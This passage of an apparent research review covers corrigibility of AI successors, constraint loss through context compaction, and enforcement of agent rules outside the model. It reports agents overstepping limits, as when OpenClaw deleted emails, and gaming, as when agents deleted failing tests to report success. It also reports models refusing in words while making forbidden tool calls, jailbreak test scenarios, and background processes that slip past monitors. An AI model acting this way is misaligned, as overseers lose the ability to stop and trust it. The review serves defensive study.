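None of these experiments let an agent build another agent, and the basic transformation doesn't make successors correctable. In the earlier example, the successor with a stop command was worth 95 points and the one without was worth 100. Suppose 2 of the 5 missing points come from the time spent writing and testing the command, and 3 from the chance that the team will use it. The agent makes its prediction as if it could refuse updates to itself, but even then the team could halt the successor. The gap therefore stays at 5 points, and the agent builds the successor without a stop command.

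Hudson's recursive version makes two changes. It lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of all its "secondary agents", a term that covers subagents, successors and anything they build in turn. The prediction then leaves out the 3 points that the team's interference would cost. It also subtracts a penalty δ_P for any action in a set A_NRC, which contains the actions that create agents without this same recursive property. With the penalty written out, the reward is

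R_RC(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) − δ_P · 1[a ∈ A_NRC] + δ · 1[i = 1].

The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of Q_G, so that no gain in Q_G can outweigh it. If those values run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 is enough. With a bonus of 1, the correctable successor scores 98 + 1 = 99 and the uncorrectable one scores 100 − 101 + 1 = 0. The agent builds the correctable successor and accepts updates to both itself and its successor.

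This works for every goal the basic version covers, and the agent loses no performance on the penalised goal before the first update request (Theorem 3.6 in the paper). Measured by its original goal, though, the coding agent gives up 2 points for the stop command. That seems a reasonable sacrifice, and it settles how much of its normal goal an agent should give up to keep its successors stoppable, which the 2015 desiderata left open. Here the agent gives up as much as it must to avoid the actions in A_NRC.

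The theorem's most demanding assumption is that this set is known. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests that, for now, designers could approximate the set as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would miss the coding agent starting a copy of its model outside the harness or scheduling a clean-up script, because neither involves training. If an unlisted action produces the uncorrectable successor, that successor avoids the penalty, however large, and earns 100 + 1 = 101 points, which is more than the correctable one earns.

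The same loophole led Soares and colleagues to reject penalties. The basic transformation was meant to avoid it by not requiring designers to list every way an agent might block an update. But the recursive version requires them to list every way an agent might create another agent.

A different approach, which Elliott Thornley calls POST-agency (2025), changes how an agent compares outcomes. As Hudson describes it, the agent compares only histories of the same length, so it won't give anything up to lengthen its own history by avoiding shutdown. Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance, and that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

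Whether a rule of this kind would protect successors depends on whose history counts. If only the agent's own running time counts, the agent can run equally long whichever successor follows it, so it prefers the one worth 100. If the history runs until the last descendant stops, the agent no longer cares about the 3 points lost to interruptions. But among histories of the same length, the successor without a stop command is still 2 points ahead because it takes less time to build. The agent would need a further reason, beyond the comparison rule, to give up those 2 points.

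### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* puts correction ahead of the task directly. The agent has five separate objectives, each with its own weight:

| Objective | What the agent gains or loses by | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | waiting for approval (+1), or acting or switching itself off without it (−1) | 10 |
| Switch access | leaving the off switch as usable as before (0), or less usable (down to −1) | 7 |
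| Truthfulness | making only true statements (+1), or any false one (−1) | 6 |
| Low impact | preserving what it could do later (0), or changing it (down to −1) | 5 |
| Task | doing the job well or badly (from +1 to −1) | 1 |

The example weights satisfy the inequalities that the proof requires, if the smallest possible impact penalty is half a point. An agent that acts without approval loses 20 points on deference and can gain at most 19 in return (12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task), so it always waits for approval. A coding agent built this way would ask before every action, including editing a file or starting a subagent.

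Nayebi models self-replication as a "spawn" action that starts a new process from given code, model weights or a prompt. The definition of corrigibility requires every spawned agent to meet the same conditions in all later rounds. The design satisfies this by defining the spawn action so that each new agent inherits the five objectives word for word. The agent never chooses between the successors worth 95 and 100, because it has no action that builds the one worth 100.

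The correctability of descendants therefore depends on an assumption about how they are launched. The assumption may be realistic for subagents, since a harness could be designed so that only it can start them. It is less realistic for the clean-up script, which the coding agent can create by writing a file and scheduling it, without any spawn action. A person would still have to approve those steps, but might not recognise that together they create a descendant. The low-impact objective provides only weak backup protection, because it belongs to the family of impact measures that Armstrong's robot evaded by assembling a helper. Nayebi also accepts that an attacker could overwrite a descendant's objectives, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility.

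The guarantee over several rounds also requires the weights to outweigh everything that later rounds could bring, because an agent that cares about the future might break a rule now to gain more later. Even in the best case, raising the weights achieves this only if the agent's discount factor γ is below one third, meaning that a reward in the next round counts for less than a third of the same reward now. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards.

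In practice the agent would have to learn its objectives from data, and it would plan imperfectly. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step within T rounds is then at most

ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and C depends on how far the weights exceed their minimum. With γ = 0.3 and ten rounds, the sum is about 73,000. If C is 1, a combined error of one in a million guarantees only that the chance of failure stays below about 7 per cent. Actual failure rates could be far lower than this bound, but the theorem would offer little assurance about a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps.

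An obedient agent does not necessarily do any good. Nayebi gives the example of a fully corrigible agent that carries out one harmful action after another because its overseer approves everything. The proof that people benefit overall assumes that the overseer stops the agent whenever its plan is worse than a shutdown.

### Correctability as the only aim

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose removing the task from the agent's goal. The agent would aim only to preserve and increase its principal's power to understand, guide and correct it. The principal is the person or group the agent works for. The agent would still do useful work, because instructions are one way a principal corrects an agent. If the principal asks for pictures of cats and the agent ignores the request, the principal has lost some control over it.

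The premise that nothing in the goal favours correctable successors is false for this goal. An agent that people can't stop reduces their power, so building one defeats its builder's only aim. Designers also don't have to list the actions that create other agents. A script that runs after the halt counts against the goal as much as a new model does, provided the agent realises that its principal couldn't stop the script. The proposal is therefore more general than a penalty on listed actions, but it depends more on the agent's judgement.

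Potham and Harms illustrate the intended behaviour with short stories that could serve as training material. In one, the principal orders a computer-chip factory and suggests that the agent copy itself to speed up the work. The agent resists because any mistake in its thinking could multiply through the copies. It checks repeatedly that the principal understands the risk, then obeys and tests each copy for general flaws and for corrigibility towards the principal. These tests would share the blind spots of the agent that designed them, so the principal would presumably also want tests from another source.

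In another story, the principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that this is irreversible and suggests disabling him instead, but then obeys. Potham and Harms count this as correct behaviour for a purely corrigible agent. They rely on people and institutions to prevent abuse, through certified principals, audits and legal liability. They also want technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal commands. Such limits are hard to reconcile with the agent having a single aim, unless they are imposed from outside the agent.

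The proposal is a research agenda without results. Potham and Harms would train models with the new goal, test whether it holds in models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and look for hidden resistance to changes. They leave it to later research to determine whether corrigibility persists through self-modification. Ordinary training may work against corrigibility. According to a podcast summary by Wilbin, Harms believes that almost every training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

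### Whether small errors shrink

Training will probably miss its target by some margin, so it matters whether small errors grow or shrink over successive generations. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a forum post, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a corrigible agent tends to reduce them. He reasons that agents generally prefer to build agents that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will pass on the distortion, which may grow. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own still differ. Nearly corrigible systems would then move towards full corrigibility, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a basin.

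Potham and Harms similarly hypothesize that an agent trained to empower its principal may see that it can do so better by becoming even more corrigible.

In a simple model, let dₙ be generation n's shortfall from full corrigibility, and let dₙ₊₁ = r · dₙ. The claim is that r is below 1 once d is small enough. If the first generation falls short by 10 per cent and r is 0.5, the shortfall five generations later is 0.3 per cent. If r is 1.2, it is 25 per cent. A basin would also change the earlier estimate of how soon a rule is lost over repeated handoffs, which assumed that later generations never repair a loss.

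A LessWrong post from December 2025, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects to this picture. It describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about how engineers iterate on a design. They test a system to find problems, work out the causes and design fixes, and they need corrigibility because a system without it generally has an incentive to interfere. If that is right, much of the reduction in errors comes from the engineers, and r would be below 1 only for errors that they can find, understand and fix in time.

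The type of error matters too. Suppose the coding agent has misunderstood how the team likes its files organised. If it wants successors that follow the team's wishes, it can build one that asks the team and corrects the error. But if the agent has learned to defer to whoever holds the administrator password, it will build successors that do the same and test them carefully for that trait. Christiano's argument gives it no reason to change, because it already regards the password holder as its overseer. The basin would then pull the whole lineage towards deferring to the wrong person.

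The claim therefore looks plausible for errors about what the overseer wants, but much weaker for errors about who the overseer is or what counts as a correction. Experiments could test this by planting both types of error and tracking them through several generations of agents.

### The risk of locking a property in

If designers found a property that survived in every successor, they might be unable to change it later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise this objection in a different setting. They ask how the United States could assure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to guarantee that American AI systems would refuse to help it do so. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, the guarantee would have to cover the successors too. They consider a rule under which system n refuses to help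 create system n + 1 unless n + 1 will include the guarantee.

They expect the rule to be extremely hard to implement, since developers can't yet reliably steer the behaviour of even one system. They also see two dangers if it worked. The rule would deliberately suppress the ability to modify an AI system's goals, which researchers often regard as a prerequisite for reducing accidents. The same technology could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles indefinitely.

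For correctability, the objection becomes a dilemma. If people can order an agent to stop being correctable, a single mistaken or malicious order can free the agent and everything it builds afterwards from correction. If they can't, they may be stuck with any mistake the designers made in defining correction, such as specifying the wrong channel for it or the wrong people to give it.

Hudson accepts the first risk. The transformed goal allows updates to any goal at any time, including, it seems, a goal that isn't corrigible. Hudson warns that someone could use this to redirect a beneficial system towards private interests, so designers must be careful about who may use the update channels. In the recursive version, the penalty applies even if the team orders the agent to build an ordinary successor, so the team would first have to update the agent's own goal.

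Potham and Harms's agent would also accept such a change. In one story, the principal tells it to treat a friend, Harry, as a second principal. The agent warns that this seems a very bad idea, confirms that the principal is certain, and then changes itself. Nayebi's hard-wired objectives come closer to lock-in, because every spawned agent copies them word for word, including any flaw in how they measure truthfulness or impact.

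Shutdown makes the objection less serious for correctability than for the guarantee that Patell and Guest consider. That guarantee is meant to bind the people who operate the system, so an easy way to escape it would defeat its purpose, but correctability is meant to serve them. If a lineage has a badly defined goal, operators who can stop every member can discard the lineage and start again, though they lose its work in progress.

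That remedy is available only to someone the agent's successors recognise as entitled to stop them. Suppose every successor of the coding agent defers to the engineer who set up the first one, and she leaves the company. Unless she has transferred her authority to a colleague, the agents will keep obeying her and may treat the team's orders as interference.

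## How constraints are lost in plans, memory and tool calls

The coding agent can lose the rule "ask before deleting" within an afternoon, after someone states the rule and before the agent deletes a file. This can happen even if the agent doesn't build a successor and has no goal that conflicts with the rule.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. They define it as the loss of a safety constraint's "operational force" in the course of an agent's work. A constraint has that force under four conditions:

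1. It is available at the point of action.
2. It goes with the authority the agent is using.
3. A person or program can check it against what the action will really do.
4. People can reconstruct afterwards why the action went ahead.

For the coding agent, the first condition fails if the rule is missing from the text the model reads when it decides to delete. The second fails if the agent's permissions let it delete without approval. The third fails if a program checks only for the delete command and the agent empties the file instead. The fourth fails if the log records the deletion but not who approved it. A rule can govern an action that nobody recorded, but without the record, the team can't tell approved deletions from unapproved ones, so it may not notice that the rule has stopped working.

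Li and colleagues distinguish five modes of drift by where the constraint loses its force, and illustrate each with a coding agent.

| Mode | Where it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | Summaries and stored notes | A ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority drift | Delegation | Permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit live settings |
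| Information-flow drift | Messages and tool inputs | A secret access key ends up in a message between agents |
| Accountability drift | Logs | The log shows a deletion but no evidence that anyone authorised it |
| Utility-induced drift | Optimisation for success | The agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

Li and colleagues don't claim that the list of modes is complete, and the modes overlap. For example, a summary that omits a rule about secrets can lead the agent to send out a secret.

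Drift differs from several better-known failures. In reward hacking, an agent scores well on a flawed measure of success. In goal misgeneralisation, training gives a model a goal that its designers didn't intend. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Drift can occur with a sound goal and no attacker. The team states the right rule, but the rule stops governing what the agent does.

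The distinction is hardest to draw for utility-induced drift, since deleting a failing test to report success is also a standard example of reward hacking. The order of events can help tell the two apart. In the experiments in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, while the rules against cheating were still in their context, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. Cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to copy them into its summary.

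### Approving a plan in advance

Suppose the coding agent presents a plan to run the tests, remove the obsolete test files and update the documentation, and the team approves it. The agent appears to have asked before deleting, but it will decide which files are obsolete only when it reaches that step. The team has approved only a description of what to delete, so every deletion will fall under a plan that a named person approved, even though no named person approved deleting that particular file.

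The agent may also revise the plan after the team has approved it. If the tests fail because the disk is full, it might add a step that empties a folder of old results. If the harness stores the team's approval as a single "yes" for the whole session, that "yes" also covers the new step, which nobody has seen. Preventing all revisions would make the agent much less useful, so the harness would have to compare each revision with the approved version and ask the team again whenever a new deletion appears.

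Even when the team names the files in advance, they can change before the agent deletes them. Suppose the team approves the deletion of twelve named files at 10:00, a colleague adds new tests to one of them at 10:30, and the agent deletes all twelve at 11:00. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, which read the state of something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed. Based on the tool calls each test task required, the paper classed a task as vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same.

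*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) finds that the gap can occur even within a single step of a web-browsing agent. The agent chooses a button, the page changes, and the click does something else. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that work on browser agents has found such gaps to be common and exploitable in ten open-source agents. Much of this research is about attackers, but a colleague who edits a file during the gap can do the same damage.

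Suppose a team approves a deletion at ten o'clock based on the effect it would have then, but the agent carries it out at eleven, when the state of the world may have changed. The approval covers the deletion only if the actual effect matches the expected one in the respects the team cared about.

Shortening the interval between approval and deletion helps. If somebody changes one of the twelve files about once every eight hours, at random times, the chance that the approval is out of date is about 12 per cent after an hour and 0.2 per cent after a minute. As a stronger safeguard, the team can record the contents of each file when it approves the deletion, and have the file system refuse the deletion if they have changed. The team can do this for its own files but not for another company's web page. Asking again before every step would also work, though people who receive dozens of requests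 an hour may stop reading them.

### What a summary leaves out

The team at least sees the plan. It may never see the summary that replaces the agent's memory of the conversation.

Such compaction usually begins when the conversation has nearly filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The harness then prompts a model to write the summary. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rely on such summaries, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026).

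Suppose the team's first message told the coding agent to tidy the tests and to ask before deleting anything. The agent has found forty duplicate files and is about to ask when compaction begins. The summary gives the goal as tidying the tests, lists the finished folders, and names removing the forty duplicates as the next step. It describes the work accurately but omits the rule about asking, so the deletion the agent was going to propose now looks like an instruction. Unless the harness has kept the original message, the agent cannot discover the omission.

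In the preprint *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after their context is compacted. In each of nine tasks, an agent received a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, then did routine work, and finally got a request that would break the rule. Seven models attempted each task three times under each condition. No model broke the rule when it was fully visible in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from 0 to 59 per cent across models. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47 per cent of runs.

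In a larger set of compacted conversations, some containing text planted to distort the summary, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived in the summary and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it didn't. To test whether the missing rule was the cause, Chen edited summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

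The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. A team could therefore choose an agent model that rarely breaks rules, but lose that benefit by using a cheaper model to write the summaries.

Chen also found that the loss falls mainly on rules particular to one organisation. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. Training already leads models to refuse many requests that would break general norms, whereas a rule about where to send reports, for example, exists only in the context. The effect also depended on where the rule was stated. Violations did not rise when it was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses exclude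 from compaction. They rose by 50 points when it came from the user, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

These figures come from severe compaction, as Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Rules survived in 88 per cent of 300-word summaries but only 23 per cent of 15-word ones.

The mailbox test in *Lost in Context Compaction* gives similar results in a different setting. Agents deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they made deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction to wait (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 where it had kept the instruction (8 per cent), though two sessions are too few to estimate the second rate precisely.

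Estimates of how often rules survive differ much more. In its main experiments, *Lost in Context Compaction* inserted a rule into long conversations and found that summaries kept it 17 per cent of the time on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports an 81 per cent survival rate in real coding sessions, but that includes descriptions of what to build, which survived 94 per cent of the time. Instructions about how to work survived 64 per cent of the time, and instructions about what to leave alone 63 per cent, so the rate to compare with 17 per cent is nearer 64 per cent.

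Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the set-up. The 17 per cent figure comes mostly from smaller models summarising about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), in which the inserted rule often had little to do with the surrounding text. But in the same study, no summariser kept more than 29 per cent of the rules that occurred naturally in software projects. A team can't safely assume either survival rate for its own agent, and it won't find the right one with a short trial, because in one set of conversations about 90 per cent of rules survived when the text was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer survived as the text grew.

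The losses accumulate because each new summary builds on the last. In the coding benchmark with three rules against cheating, an average of 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.4 after the fifteenth. This happened even though the harness's prompt included an explicit instruction to keep the user's constraints in the summary. The researchers suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and leaves out the rules because it needs them only to do the task correctly.

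Developers who watch only task scores could easily miss the loss of a constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted their context early or late. An agent can recover the state of its work by rereading its files, but a rule typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

### The OpenClaw mailbox

The mailbox test was modelled on Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts that she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. It trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

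The press accounts all rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots. The explanation is also hers, and she was not certain of all of it. Before the incident she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she said afterwards that she might have missed one.

In a later exchange, reported in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue asks the agent whether it remembers being told to wait for approval, and it replies that it does and that it broke the rule. This seems to contradict her explanation that compaction removed the rule from its context. But her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given the same reply even if the rule had been missing while it was deleting her emails. The reply is therefore weak evidence either way. The later experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind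 of failure, which makes her explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

The agent then wrote a new rule into its memory file, MEMORY.md, requiring it to show a plan and get approval before executing. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes the file's contents as effectively surviving compaction. Chen's results suggest that this depends on the harness. The rule returns each time if the harness rereads the file after every compaction, but it can disappear like anything else in the conversation if the harness loads the file only once. The rule also has the weaknesses of approving a plan in advance.

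### Keeping the rule in view

The most direct remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. The harness stores the rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction, a method Chen calls constraint pinning. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. In a further test with three models, agents still completed 99 per cent of the actions the rules allowed. *Lost in Context Compaction* uses a separate program to extract the rules before summarising, and more than 90 per cent of them were preserved in its controlled tests.

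Pinning works only for rules that someone can quote. If the team and the agent have settled into a habit of checking with each other, there may be no sentence to pin. Even when a rule is in the context, the agent may not follow it. In the mailbox test, restating the instruction reduced unauthorised deletions but did not end them.

A larger context window would postpone compaction, but models use information less reliably as the context grows, even when none of it has been removed, according to *Slipstream* (2026). Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which prohibitions had less effect as conversations grew longer.

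Pinning therefore meets only the first of Li and colleagues' four conditions. They propose keeping constraints as signed records outside the model, where a program checks them before each critical action.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A model can also have the rule in its context and say it won't break it when it has already done so through a tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested how often an agent's written reply and its tool calls diverge in this way.

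Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven scenarios requesting something forbidden, such as patient records. Five of the seven used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, and the other two asked directly. Each field also had two legitimate requests as controls. The researchers varied the wording of the requests, whether the system prompt was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use, and whether a program monitored or blocked forbidden calls. They repeated each combination three times and obtained 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 involved forbidden requests.

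A run counted as a GAP case if the model attempted at least one forbidden call but its final reply refused the request and disclosed none of the planted personal data. The table gives GAP cases as a percentage of all runs with forbidden requests. The second column shows how often each model attempted no forbidden call under the neutral prompt.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | GAP, neutral prompt | GAP, safety prompt | GAP, tool-use prompt |
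|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

The safety prompt told models to check that an action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools. Under that prompt, 219 GAP cases remained, about 5 per cent of runs, and every model produced some. Refusals were least reliable for GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79 per cent). In all 211, an overseer who read only its replies would have failed at the first step of the correction path, seeing the problem.

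A low GAP rate doesn't mean a model is safe, because a model that never refuses has a rate of zero. Claude's high score in the second column is also less impressive than it looks, because the model called no tools in 74 per cent of neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. The tools were simulated, and in most fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do harm.

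Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that came after all the tool calls, so some models may have fetched the data, recognised the problem and then declined to pass it on. That is better than refusing while knowingly carrying out the request. Cartagena and Teixeira answer that the forbidden query is itself the violation. Their answer is stronger for deletions, because refusing afterwards doesn't restore the file.

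Blocking forbidden tool calls reduced the amount of personal data in models' replies but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted such calls. The experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak and decided not to comply, but then requested four sets of live credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop anything improper. The controls blocked the request, but on a system without them, the same reasoning could have exposed the credentials.

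### Processes that outlive the call

A tool call can end while the work it started continues. Suppose the coding agent runs a clean-up script in the background:

1. The harness opens a command shell and passes it the agent's command.
2. The shell starts the script as a separate process and returns at once.
3. The harness reports to the model that the command succeeded, which ends the tool call.
4. The shell closes, but the operating system keeps the script running.
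5. The script deletes files for the next hour, using the permissions of the account that launched it.

Like the script scheduled for midnight, this one keeps running if the team halts the agent. A time limit on the tool call may also fail to stop it, since the call finished within a second.

Checking each tool call separately can miss harm that comes from combining calls. Writing a script and running one are both ordinary work for a coding agent, for example, but together they can be dangerous. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that they check only one call at a time, and cite research in which attackers combined individually harmless calls into harmful sequences with a success rate above 90 per cent.

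The harness can limit the problem by running all of an agent's tools inside a container, an isolated environment that an operator can shut down as a whole. Shutting it down would end the clean-up script and anything else the agent had started there, but not a job the agent had started on a cloud service. Killing every process on the local machine, as Yue did, would not end that job either. When a cloud job starts, the harness needs to record the job's identifier and a working way to cancel it, because the agent that started it may no longer be running when someone needs to stop it.

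## Keeping constraints as signed state outside the model

Pinning a rule keeps it in the model's context, but the model can still break it. Li and colleagues propose having a separate program enforce the rules for every action that could do serious damage. Their design, Constraint State Governance (CSG), stores the rules as data in that program. The agent can't delete a file, send data outside the company or delegate a task unless the program allows it. Li and colleagues call the design a blueprint, and they have built and tested only a small part of it.

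### A rule as a signed token

The design relies on two standard cryptographic tools. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a piece of data and that nobody has changed it since. The governance program, G, turns each rule into a signed token:

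ρₖ = Sign_G(k, H(cₖ), predₖ, scopeₖ, priorityₖ, ttlₖ, νₖ).

For the coding agent's rule, the token might look like this:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Identifier | Rule 7 |
| H(cₖ) | Hash of the rule's text | Fingerprint of "Ask before deleting any file" |
| predₖ | Condition the program can check | A named person has approved each file to be deleted |
| scopeₖ | Where the rule applies | The whole repository |
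| priorityₖ | Rank if rules conflict | Above "finish the clean-up today" |
| ttlₖ | Expiry | End of the project |
| νₖ | Version | 1 |

The program enforces the predicate, not the text, and the signature protects a faulty predicate as securely as a correct one.

The tokens are part of a larger governance state, Bₜ, which also contains a map of each agent's role and authority, the remaining budgets, labels on sensitive files and data, a list of revocations, and a version number. The program hashes this state together with rₜ, the latest hash in its log, to produce a digest, Dₜ = H(Bₜ ‖ rₜ). It signs the digest and sends it to agents and tools as a reference to the current state.

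The revocation list lets people correct an agent without its cooperation. If the team adds the agent's authority to the list, the agent's next critical action will fail, even if the model ignores the message or never reads it. But revocation doesn't end a process that the program has already admitted.

### How the program admits an action

To take a critical action, an agent submits a proposal containing the action, its reference to the current state, its capability and its evidence. A capability is a grant of authority that specifies the agent, task, scope, channels, budget and expiry, along with the authority it derives from. The program first works out what the action would read, write, delete or disclose. It then makes six checks:

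1. Freshness: does the agent's reference match the current state?
2. Capability: is the agent's grant valid and unrevoked?
3. Scope: do the action's effects stay within the grant?
4. Information flow: may the labelled data go where the action would send it?
5. Predicates: does the action satisfy every active rule?
6. Evidence: does the agent have the required justification?

The program executes the action only if it passes every check. Either way, the program writes a record eₜ of the proposal, the decision and the reason, and updates the log's hash to rₜ₊₁ = H(rₜ ‖ H(eₜ)). Because each hash depends on the one before, altering an old record changes every later hash.

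Li and colleagues illustrate this with three agents that fix a login bug in a private repository. The patching agent can edit files only in src/auth/. A debugging agent runs the tests, and a cleanup agent can delete only temporary files. Among other things, the rules forbid deleting tests or sending proprietary code outside.

The patching agent proposes an edit to src/auth/login.py and submits a failing login test as evidence. The edit passes every check, so the program allows it. The command to delete tests/test_auth.py would remove the failing test, but the program rejects it because it breaks the rule protecting tests or lacks the required evidence. If the cleanup agent proposed the deletion, it would also fail the scope check, since the test isn't a temporary file.

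The program also refuses actions based on an outdated handoff. Suppose the patching agent hands the rest of the repair to a second agent at 2:00, and at 2:10 the team adds a rule against changing how login sessions expire. At 2:15 the second agent proposes an edit using the 2:00 reference. The edit fails the freshness check, so the agent has to fetch the current state and try again. Even without this check, the program would test the edit against the new rule, because it takes the rules from its own state and not from the handoff. The check mainly forces the agent to plan with the current rules.

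Taken literally, this check is too strict for agents working in parallel. The digest includes the log's latest hash, which changes with every record, so each agent's action would make every other agent's reference stale. A practical version would probably compare only the rules and permissions.

### What the guarantee depends on

Li and colleagues state an invariant, a property that holds throughout the system's operation. If a critical action takes place, the program admitted it under the current signed rules, with valid authority, permitted information flow and recorded evidence. Once the program has announced a log hash, nobody can alter the earlier records without detection. The invariant rests on four assumptions:

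1. Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.
2. Nobody can forge a signature.
3. Every critical action passes through the program, a condition called complete mediation.
4. Every rule has a sound predicate over the effects that the program extracts from an action.

The proof is short because the program executes only what it admits and admits only what passes every check. The first two assumptions are standard in cryptography, so the guarantee's practical value depends on the other two.

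The invariant guarantees only that an action passed the checks, and the action can still break a rule if it has an effect the program didn't extract. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) writes the missing condition as Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), which means that everything action a does in state S must be among the effects the monitor verified. A changed tool can violate this condition by doing more than its name suggests. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) likewise treats complete mediation and correct extraction as separate obligations.

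The coding agent's background clean-up script shows how the two assumptions are related. The program can read the script before launch and predict what it will delete, which depends on extraction, or it can check each deletion as it happens, which depends on mediation. Checking each deletion is safer because no program can predict the effects of every possible script. That requires a check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file deletion.

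Most of today's controls sit above the kernel. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect, and compares what controls recorded with what the kernel observed. Five of the paths avoid every control above the kernel, so combining several such controls doesn't help. These five include background processes and jobs handed to a scheduler, the two ways the coding agent launched its scripts. The researchers tested only four paths and derived the results for the others from the designs. In a set-up that combined the harness's permission checks with a gateway for tool calls, 8 of 15 test actions took effect unchecked.

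Moving the check into the kernel catches considerably more violations. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, tested their own kernel-level system on 190 simulated traces of coding work, of which 114 contained a violation. It detected 77 per cent of the violations, compared with 34 to 40 per cent for three systems that check tool calls. The other systems caught almost none of the violations hidden by harmless-looking commands. But a kernel-level control checks only the events its developers have connected it to. When Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, 8 of their 15 actions bypassed it, including all 7 tool calls.

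The kernel is also a poor place to enforce a rule like "do not send proprietary code outside". It can detect that a process has opened a network connection, but it cannot determine which task the connection serves or, in general, what the data means. *Tether* (2026) argues that nobody can reconstruct an arbitrary process's exact data flow from its requests to the operating system. Its monitor therefore overestimates what a command might disclose, which makes it more likely to refuse harmless commands.

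Enforcement therefore depends mostly on complete mediation for deletions on the team's own machine, and mostly on extraction for disclosures. Moving the check into the kernel makes extraction harder. Extraction seems the more demanding assumption overall, because engineers can find and close gaps in mediation but cannot make every effect predictable.

Li and colleagues concede that their program may miss side effects, labels may be incomplete and attackers may compromise tools. They recommend that uncertain effects lead to a revised proposal, a sandboxed run or a question to a person. They claim only that a rule, once encoded, should remain in force, and don't present CSG as a replacement for sandboxes or human oversight. A monitor that must allow or refuse an action immediately will sometimes err, so the system in *Kairos* (2026) can hold back an action's effect until it has established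 whether the action is authorised. Delaying effects suits file changes better than requests whose answers the agent needs before it can continue.

### The AgentLeak replay

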